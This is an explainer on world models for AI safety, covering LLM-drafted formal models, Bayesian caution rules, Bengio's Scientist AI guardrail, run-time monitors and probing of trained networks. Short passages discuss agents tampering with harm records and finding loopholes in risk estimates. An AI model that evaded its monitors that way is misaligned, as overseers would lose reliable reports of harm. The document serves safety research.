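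A simpler count suggests that much of it is real. On average, the models had only about half the required number of players, and a safety rule can't protect a person the model leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the mechanical check on all 27 of its models in the main comparison, yet in a sample of one valid model per situation, only one of the 11 gave any player a choice between actions. Nobody can use a model without choices to compare the effects of different actions.

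The semantic check caught little of this. It passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids. The researchers wrote the criteria, and a program applied them. The researchers have also designed a review by human annotators but haven't run it yet.

### Naming the country

Each cultural scenario came in two versions, and only one named the country. Naming it changed the average semantic score by at most 0.019. Structural F1 fell for three of the four language models that the researchers report running both ways, with the largest drop for Qwen, from 0.69 to 0.54. (For DeepSeek they estimated the score without a country from the other four.)

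In one scenario, a human-resources robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the location was "Crowded India", Llama wrote an 8-state model in which the robot could get from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When it was "USA (Native American)", Llama wrote a chain of 16 states. The location label could therefore determine whether a model satisfies a rule about how much process must come before a punishment.

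That would be a serious fault, but the evidence for it is still weak. The researchers generated only one model for each condition, with some randomness in the output. In the game track, identical prompts produced different models even with the randomness setting at zero. Some of the differences between countries may therefore be due to chance, and nobody has yet judged which differences the scenarios justify.

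### How much of the mismatch is error

The researchers wrote a single reference for each game, so a sensible model that divides the situation up differently loses points. Average F1 ranged from 0.095 on one game to 0.634 on another. When five language models all disagree with the reference on the same game, the game may allow several reasonable models. The researchers also switched reasoning off in the game track and scored only first attempts, so the results probably understate what these language models can do.

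Planning problems allow a cleaner measurement, because software can test whether two versions of some problems mean the same thing. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), language models translated written tasks into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Software accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the given domain, had a valid solution and passed review by a language model.

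On one benchmark, all 59 of GPT-5.5's translations passed every check. Eleven differed in structure from the reference. Seven of those still had the same meaning, but the other four described a different task. Of Claude Opus 4.7's 60 translations, 14 differed in structure, but all 60 had the same meaning as the reference. Scores based on structure can therefore greatly overstate the number of errors, at least when the description is close to the formal version, as it was here.

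On harder problems involving time and quantities, the software accepted 98 per cent of GPT-5.5's translations, but only 7 per cent matched the reference. Rosa and colleagues had no way to test whether the other translations of these problems were equivalent to the reference, so the number of real errors is unknown.

Repairing a model until it passes doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. In one set of experiments with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, repair raised the share of accepted translations from 40 to 42 per cent but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67 to 57 per cent. The critic's errors were part of the problem. When the researchers read 24 translations themselves, they found that the critic had accepted 9 of the 17 faithful ones and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones.

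### Faithful for which question?

Djaffal and colleagues plan a review in which annotators would mark each feature as something a model must include, may plausibly include or must not include. Two quite different models of the same situation could then both be faithful. But someone still has to decide which features are required, and that depends on what the model is for.

Suppose one model of the narrow bridge has a single end state called "crash", while another distinguishes a scraped mirror from an injury. Either can be used to check whether the drivers can avoid a crash, but only the second can be used to estimate how likely it is that someone gets hurt. The first may still be the better choice for the simpler question. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to express or verify, though its predictions may be less accurate.

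A practical way to compare two drafts is to use each one to answer the question behind the decision. If the answers match, the drafts' other differences don't matter for that decision, though both drafts could still be wrong. If the answers differ, someone who knows the situation has to choose between the drafts, or the model has to include both possibilities.

In one of the cultural scenarios, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. Djaffal and colleagues argue that a faithful model should leave this conflict open rather than settle it from the name of the country.

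Allowing for more possibilities is cautious when they are things that might happen to the AI system, but reckless when they are extra options for the system itself. If the battery model included a charging point that doesn't exist, a planner could send the robot out with a low battery and rely on recharging there. The invented bids are the same kind of mistake, so adding structure by mistake isn't always safer than omitting it.

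A model that is faithful for one question can also mislead when people reuse it for another. If someone changes draft C's probabilities to, say, 60 and 40 per cent so that they sum to one, the model will run and correctly show where the robot can be during an alarm. But if a manager later uses it to schedule deliveries, it will predict that the lift fails to arrive on four calls in ten, when the true figure is one in ten.

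## Uncertainty about the model and checks while it is in use

When two drafts of a world model give different answers and nobody knows which is right, the modellers can keep both. Suppose the reservoir's outlet has a rated flow of 10 units an hour, but the operators have never released more than 6. Debris may have built up on the grid in front of it. That leaves two theories:

- $T_1$: the outlet passes whatever the controller commands, up to 10.
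- $T_2$: debris stops the outlet from passing more than 6.

Both theories fit every record, but they predict different outcomes in a storm. Suppose the water level is 80, the inflow is 12 and the controller commands 10. Under $T_1$ the level reaches 96 after 8 hours, as in the original proof. Under $T_2$ it rises by 6 an hour, and the reservoir overflows after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Bayes' rule, which earlier updated the odds of damaged insulation, has this general form for a theory $T$ and data $D$:

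$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid T)\,P(T).$$

The *prior* $P(T)$ is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and $P(D\mid T)$ is the probability of the data if the theory is true. If the operators think a blockage has a 10 per cent chance, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of $T_1$. The records are equally probable under both theories, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many years of small releases are recorded. An engineer who keeps only the best model, $T_1$, will predict no overflow, whereas averaging over both theories gives a 10 per cent chance of one.

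In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things people can't risk from a superintelligent AI. Here the operators could avoid such a prediction by releasing 8 units on a calm day and watching the gauge. In other cases, the only experiment that would distinguish between the theories is the dangerous action itself.

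### Sampling theories in proportion to their probability

A world model written as a program has far more possible versions than any computer could score, so modellers can only approximate the posterior. Bengio's *AI Scientists* proposes training neural networks to do this, as Dalrymple does. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also suggests Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples.

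A *generative flow network* is a neural network that builds theories piece by piece and learns to produce each one with its posterior probability. The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes, where each junction is a partial theory and each end point is a complete one. Training adjusts the flows until the flow into each junction equals the flow out, and each complete theory receives a flow of $P(D\mid T)P(T)$.

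Suppose a sound outlet scores 6, an outlet blocked by debris scores 3 and one blocked by silt scores 1. The network first chooses between "sound" and "blocked", whose flows (total scores) are 6 and 4, so it picks "blocked" 40 per cent of the time. After choosing "blocked", it picks debris three times out of four. The complete theories therefore appear 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, in proportion to their scores, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return the sound outlet every time. Training takes a lot of computation, but each sample afterwards takes little, which helps if software has to consult the posterior before every action. However, the network can miss a whole family of theories during training, and its samples will not show the omission.

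*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a population of candidate programs and revises it as records arrive. Suppose the software draws 1,000 programs from the prior, 900 with a sound outlet and 100 with a blocked one. After each new record, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that record. If the reading after a test release is 18 times as likely with a blockage, the total weights of the sound and blocked groups are then in the ratio 900 to 1,800. The software draws a new population according to the weights, with about 333 sound outlets and 667 blocked ones. It also makes small edits to the programs, because otherwise the population would soon consist of copies of a few. A language model can propose those edits, much as it repairs drafts in the loop described earlier, and a statistical rule determines which ones to accept so that the population continues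 to approximate the posterior.

Both methods are poor at finding improbable theories. If a theory has a posterior probability of 0.001, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. Missing it hardly matters for an ordinary forecast but can matter a great deal for safety, since it may be the only theory that predicts a disaster.

### Listening to the most pessimistic plausible theory

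Averaging can also hide a danger that the samples include. Bengio and colleagues compare the posterior to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. If that person is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. The committee could always listen to whoever predicts the most harm, but then anyone with a far-fetched theory could block everything. So the researchers weigh predicted harm by plausibility. For a proposed action $x$, their simplest rule finds the theory

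$$\tilde T=\arg\max_T\; P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,T,D)$$

and rejects the action if $\tilde T$ gives too high a probability of harm. In the storm, the product is $0.9\times 0=0$ for the sound outlet and $0.1\times 1=0.1$ for the blocked one. The rule therefore uses the blocked outlet's prediction, which is certain overflow, and rejects the plan.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. The reservoir observations aren't independent, because each hour's level depends on the last. The final assumption also fails as long as nobody releases more than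 6 units, because the two theories about the outlet then predict the same observations.

A second rule drops the assumptions about independence and distinct predictions. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory $n$ if

$$P(T_n\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(T_m\mid D),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the rule is. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. With $\alpha=0.05$ the blocked outlet stays in, because 0.1 is more than 0.05, and the rule rejects the plan. With $\alpha=0.2$ the blocked outlet drops out and the plan goes ahead.

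The guarantee for this rule holds because data seldom count heavily against the theory that produced them. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. So if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the bound on harm holds. If the outlet really is blocked, which had a prior of 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.005. The value of 0.05 gave the right answer in the storm, but it supports a guarantee of less than 50 per cent. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior, and in practice someone has to decide the least likely theory that the rule should protect against.

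Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a certain threshold made the machine explode, so the agent's interest in high payouts conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. So $\alpha$ controls how cautious the rule is, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer the rule to averaging. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, there were many explosions when it allowed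 a 10 per cent risk per action. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be $1-0.9^{25}\approx 0.93$.

The cautious set also helps when an agent could tamper with the records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records harm. The two agree while the recording works, so data from that period cannot separate them, and a small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would begin to favour the second theory, which is wrong.

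### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One intended use is to help people build more capable AI more safely than they could by relying on AI agents. Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal non-profit LawZero, describes another use in *Introducing LawZero*. A predictor with no memory estimates whether an untrusted agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system rejects the action if so.

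LawZero has since worked out the design in more detail. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency depends on means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence, and they try to limit the first two while increasing the third. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument for the safety of the central component, the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability of a statement written in ordinary language.

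The training data separate facts from claims. If an engineer's website calls the outlet sound, the data record only that the engineer made the claim. Whether the outlet is sound is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write without learning to imitate it. (The paper lists what this conversion of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.)

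Training also uses a fixed set of data and doesn't reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property that LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the risk this addresses with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make it true. A predictor trained on how its forecasts turned out could similarly learn to influence events so that its forecasts come true. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers when asked.

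The guardrail uses this ability to decide whether to withhold an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, then a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The formal rule compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, answering would raise the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42-fold.

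Training could still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\;\le\; C\,R.$$

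If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion. The inequality takes a few lines to prove, but showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is difficult.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users by sending each one 100 messages that the guardrail should have stopped. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They note that the theorem itself doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does, and the mistakes could easily have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly rates one manipulative style of message as harmless might approve all 10,000, and the share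 would then be much nearer 1 per cent. Red-teamers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but Bengio and colleagues accept that failing to find them would not confirm the claim.

The argument also defines danger by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If nothing in the data points to the upstream gate, a perfectly trained Predictor could approve a plan that floods the valley and still count as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument concerns hidden goals and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. The engineering is at an early stage. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate core components at scale.

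### Priors, missing theories and too much caution

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends on the prior, which somebody has to choose. Bayesians usually reply that enough data will outweigh the prior, which is true if the theories predict different data. The outlet's theories predicted the same data, so the odds stayed at 9 to 1. For an action unlike any in the records, the prior may determine the answer.

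Modellers often give shorter theories higher priors. But adding a debris grid to a program takes only one extra line, which is little evidence of how often grids get blocked. Modellers could instead favour whatever a neural network learns easily, but then the posterior will resemble a large collection of ordinary networks and share their common mistakes. The best reply to both problems is probably that people can argue about an explicit prior. An engineer who has seen the grid can object to the 10 per cent prior, just as a hydrologist can object to an inflow limit. Bengio and colleagues add that someone could design a prior, or select the data, to steer the Predictor towards harm, so both need auditing.

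A deeper objection is that the true theory may not be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then concentrates on the theories that best match the distribution of the data. Those theories could model the river very well but leave out the gate. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial theories, which resemble the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. For example, "Something upstream could add water that we haven't modelled" is vague, but it can be true without a complete model of the river.

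Vague theories of this kind make the last problem worse because they can imply that almost any plan might cause harm. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how much their rule can overestimate harm, and they warn that some simple theories might keep classifying harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system receives. A possible remedy is a mentor who shows the system safe actions.

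LawZero's guardrail compares an action with doing nothing. This removes some false alarms, because the guardrail doesn't count harm that would have happened anyway. The comparison works only if doing nothing is reasonably safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that other settings need a conservative default action. For example, doing nothing is unsafe for a reservoir in a storm, because the water keeps rising if the guardrail rejects every command to the outlet.

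### Possibilities without probabilities

The operators could also choose not to assign the blockage a probability. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty expressed as a set of possibilities without probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known odds. The range of inflows in the reservoir proof and the set of ways a warehouse worker might move are examples. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guaranteed safe AI system to use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them.

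If the operators use a set of possibilities without probabilities, nobody has to defend the 10 per cent figure, but a blockage with a one-in-a-million chance would rule out the plan just as firmly. Probabilities let the operators weigh the risk of a blockage against the cost of lowering the reservoir, though a guessed probability can be mistaken for a measured one.

One useful compromise is to give a probability as a range. If the operators can say only that the chance of a blockage is between 2 and 30 per cent, the chance of overflow in the storm has the same range. If their limit is 5 per cent, they can see that the decision depends on something they don't know, and send someone to look at the grid. The second of the cautious rules is another compromise. It uses probabilities to decide which theories to take seriously, then plans for the worst of those theories regardless of their probabilities.

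### Small errors over many steps

Even a very accurate model becomes unreliable over a long enough run. If the model has a chance $e$ of being wrong at each step, the chance that it gets all $n$ steps right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, the chance of no error is about 0.37. For a 99 per cent chance of no error in 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps.

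The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is $e$ given that every earlier step was right. Independent errors satisfy this, but real errors often occur together. At one extreme, the only possible error might be in a constant that every step uses. If that constant has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the whole run is error-free with probability 0.999. At the other extreme, exactly one step in every run of 1,000 is wrong, chosen at random. Each step still has a 0.001 chance of error, but no run is error-free. We can therefore infer very little about a long run from the error rate per step without also knowing how the errors are related.

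The rate can also be misleading. Engineers usually measure it on recorded actions, but a planner looks for actions with good predicted results, which include actions whose results the model overestimates. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents that learn to find loopholes in an estimate of risk.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail could allow many answers that are each within the risk limit but together cause serious harm. Their argument therefore needs a separate assumption about the whole sequence of answers. One way to meet it would be to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the answers.

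### Comparing the model with what happens

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks, during use, whether observations still agree with the world model. The river gauge with an alarm set at 12 would be a simple one. The classic method for deriving monitors is ModelPlex, which the computer scientists Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014. It starts from a model for which someone has already proved safety, and derives an arithmetic test on successive observations. The test passes only if the model allows the step from one observation to the next. For the reservoir, the test is

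$$0\;\le\;\ell_{t+1}-\ell_t+r_t\;\le\;12.$$

The middle expression is the inflow that the level gauge implies. If the upstream gate opens and the water rises from 80 to 90 during an hour of full release, the implied inflow is $90-80+10=20$, and the monitor raises an alarm. As long as the test passes, everything that has happened is consistent with the model, so the proof applies to the real reservoir up to that point. ModelPlex can also derive a test that checks the controller's commands before they take effect.

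Measurement errors complicate this check. If each gauge reading can be off by half a unit, the implied inflow can be off by 1, and a true inflow of 12 may look like 13. The operators might raise the alarm threshold to 13 to avoid false alarms. But the 8-hour proof fails for any inflow above 12.5, so the reservoir could still overflow even if the readings pass the relaxed test.

An alarm also has to leave enough time for people or a *fallback controller*, a simpler system that takes over, to act. Say the upstream gate takes 3 hours to close. If it opens just after an hourly check, the level could rise by 10 before the alarm and by another 30 before the gate shuts, so the operators would need the water at 60 or lower when the gate opened. To calculate this, they have to assume that inflow never exceeds 20, even when their main model is wrong. The fallback therefore depends on a second world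 model with looser limits, which someone also has to audit.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the world model separate from the safety filter, the component that accepts, changes or rejects each action. The world model would pass on its predictions together with any assumptions that current evidence doesn't support. The system could then gather more information, revise the model, hand over control or take no action.

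*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) objects that safety filters protect only locally. Suppose a filter looks one hour ahead during an 8-hour storm, with the water at 80 and an inflow of 12 per hour. It lets the controller keep the outlet shut for the first hour because the level only reaches 92. But the water still rises by 2 per hour at full release, so it reaches $92+7\times 2=106$ by the end of the storm. The filter should have checked that every state it allows still leaves a safe way to continue.

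### Keeping claims tied to their conditions

A monitor may detect a change without showing how it affects safety. Zou, a researcher at the University of York, argues that a driverless car has to detect when visibility or road conditions go beyond the limits assumed in testing, and work out what that means for safety. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a type of explicit world model for this purpose. The model describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including the environment and the system's own state, and combines causal links with probabilities and logical constraints.

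A small version might link fog to how far the car's sensors can see, and that distance to a safe speed. Suppose the car takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop within a distance $d$ in metres, its speed $v$ in metres per second must satisfy

$$v+\frac{v^2}{12}\le d.$$

When fog cuts the sensors' range from 60 metres to 30, the highest safe speed falls from about 77 kilometres an hour to 50. A monitor with this model can give the car a new speed limit, while one trained only to recognise fog could only raise an alarm. An auditor can also check each link in the model separately. Zou and colleagues use driving examples to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, and say their models would support run-time monitoring.

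People also have to re-audit a model after changing it. Suppose the reservoir's operators learn about the gate and raise the inflow limit in their program from 12 to 20. The program runs and now fits the new records, but the old proof no longer holds. Changing the limit only in the monitor, to stop the alarms, is worse, because the proof of 8 safe hours then still appears valid and nothing warns the operators that its assumption is false. Zou points out that monitors, simulators, planners and safety arguments may each use different assumptions about the same system. If the operators recorded which claims depend on which assumptions, they would know what to recheck.

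Automatic updates make a model harder to audit. *Towards Safe World Models* treats feedback and updating as a separate stage in a model's life, with its own ways to fail. A posterior over theories can change with every reading, which is too often for a team to audit each version. The team could instead audit the list of theories, the prior and the update method, and require a new audit whenever someone adds a theory or changes the method.

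### Failures that a monitor shows too late

| Failure | When the monitor shows it |
|---|---|
| The upstream gate opens | At the next hourly check |
| The outlet sticks half open, so a command of 10 releases only 5 | The first time inflow exceeds 7 |
| A warehouse robot meets a forklift that its model left out | Possibly not until the collision |
| Water seeping through the dam slowly weakens it | Possibly not until the dam fails |
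| The level gauge sticks while the outlet is fully open | Never |

When the outlet is stuck, the monitor's result is the true inflow plus 5, so it exceeds 12 only when inflow passes 7. The fault can go unnoticed through months of dry weather and then set off the alarm at the start of a storm, when repairs are hardest. A test release in calm weather would find it sooner.

With the forklift, though, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the accident itself. Monitoring doesn't help with a single irreversible action, so any protection has to come from checks beforehand. Monitoring can also detect slow damage too late. A drug might harm the kidneys after a year, and thousands of patients may have taken it by the time blood tests contradict the model.

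The monitor cannot detect the stuck gauge. The gauge's reading never changes, so with 10 units leaving every hour, the implied inflow is always 10, which is within the limits. The test would keep passing while water ran over the dam, unless the operators had a second gauge or someone went to look.

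## Finding what a trained network has learned about the world

Sometimes the best predictor is a neural network. Suppose the reservoir's operators train one on a longer log of levels and releases. The upstream gate opened now and then during those years, although the log never mentions it. The network forecasts storms better than the operators' equation does, and an auditor wants to know whether it has learned anything about the gate. The auditor might make any of three claims:

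- **Decodable:** someone can tell whether the gate is open from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
- **Used:** the network's forecasts depend on that information.
- **Coherent:** the network's whole picture of the river is complete and consistent. For example, two histories that leave the river in the same condition lead to the same forecasts.

Each claim needs its own test, and a network can pass one test and fail another. Researchers have developed most of the tests on board games, street maps and planets, where they already know the right answer.

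### Reading a board from activations

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations, a linear probe for the gate is

$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

To fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, the auditor needs some days for which people know whether the gate was open. The auditor runs the network on data from those days, saves $h$, fits the probe, and tests it on the days held back from fitting.

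Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes on Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes some computation. The network received only the moves, as 60 arbitrary symbols. After it was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained again.

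The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at its best, but about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

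That conclusion turned out to depend on how they had described the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they ask whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be $+1$ for that player's discs and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. With black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the colour of a disc is

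$$\text{colour} = m \times t.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the network clearly represents both quantities. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably why the earlier probe succeeded. When an auditor's probe finds nothing, the network may therefore still hold the information, but in different variables from the ones the auditor tested for. Matching a network's variables to human concepts is itself a research problem.

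Yuan and Søgaard (2025) replicated the basic result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, and its accuracy then says little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They were probing the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about English links "cat" to tag 17, so a probe can do well only by memorising the list. They then computed

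$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5, and it could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes low selectivity to mean that nobody can tell whether the probe has picked up something irrelevant.

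Even a selective probe may find only what was already in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network has *learned* a world model only if the same kind of simple probe fails on the raw input. For instance, some language models' activations contain a rough map of the world's cities, but counts of which words occur together already contain a good deal of geography.

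The reservoir's network might well fail this test. We can tell the gate is open when the implied inflow, $\ell_{t+1}-\ell_t+r_t$, goes above 12. This inflow is a weighted sum of readings in the log, so a linear probe on those readings could detect many gate openings without the network. Finding the gate in the activations would be more impressive if the network had to infer it from subtler evidence.

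### Changing the activations

Activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change the activations that represent it and see whether the output changes to match.

Li and colleagues stopped Othello-GPT partway through its computation and picked one square, say a white disc at E6. They adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until their probe read the disc as black:

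$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal L\big(p_\theta(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with the disc changed, $\mathcal L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The network then finished its computation, and the researchers compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers also used information that the first edit hadn't changed.

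The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's list of moves, judged against the changed board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that legal play can never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing because the network can't have seen anything like those boards in training. Nanda and colleagues later got similar control with a simpler edit, adding the probe's direction to the activations.

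Edits can also show what a single prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For another network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

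In the reservoir's network, an auditor could push the activations towards "gate open" and check whether the forecast level rises by about 8 units an hour. If the forecast doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use. The network may also have a second copy of the information elsewhere, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Good directions from a bad map

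Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, examined what a network had learned about a whole domain. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into sequences with an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks to predict the next turn, using separate networks for shortest routes, shortest routes altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

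The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and linear probes could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their activations.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

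Their own tests look further ahead, drawing on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network treats as possible after the turns $s$. If two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a coherent map requires

$$L(s_1)=L(s_2).$$

To test this, the researchers sampled up to 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also allowed them after the other. A single mismatch counted as a failure. A second test used routes to different places. It measured how many of the continuations that are possible from only one of the places the network also treated as possible from only that place. All figures are percentages:

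| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 100 | 74 |

When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 66 per cent.

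Vafa and colleagues also used software to reconstruct a map from each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise make sense. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain the distortions in the network's map.

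The two Othello networks performed very differently on the same tests. On the test of whether a network allows the same continuations after different move sequences that lead to the same board, the network trained on random games scored 98 per cent and the one trained on championship games scored zero. The share of valid games the championship network produced also fell from 100 to 66 per cent when 1 per cent of its moves were replaced with random legal ones. Yet a probe could correctly read more than 90 per cent of the board's squares from this network. A probe can therefore decode the board from a network even when the network's play shows no coherent use of it.

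### Or a good map, badly read

Some of the taxi networks' poor performance came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, where the original study had used one. With no other change in method, the score for "same place, same continuations" rose to 65 per cent, and the share of valid routes under heavy detours rose to 85 per cent. They then added a second training task, in which a small extra network predicted the main network's next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This rewards the main network for storing everything relevant about the journey so far in one state. The scores rose again, to 71 and 95 per cent. The reconstructed map still had a few false streets, most of them local.

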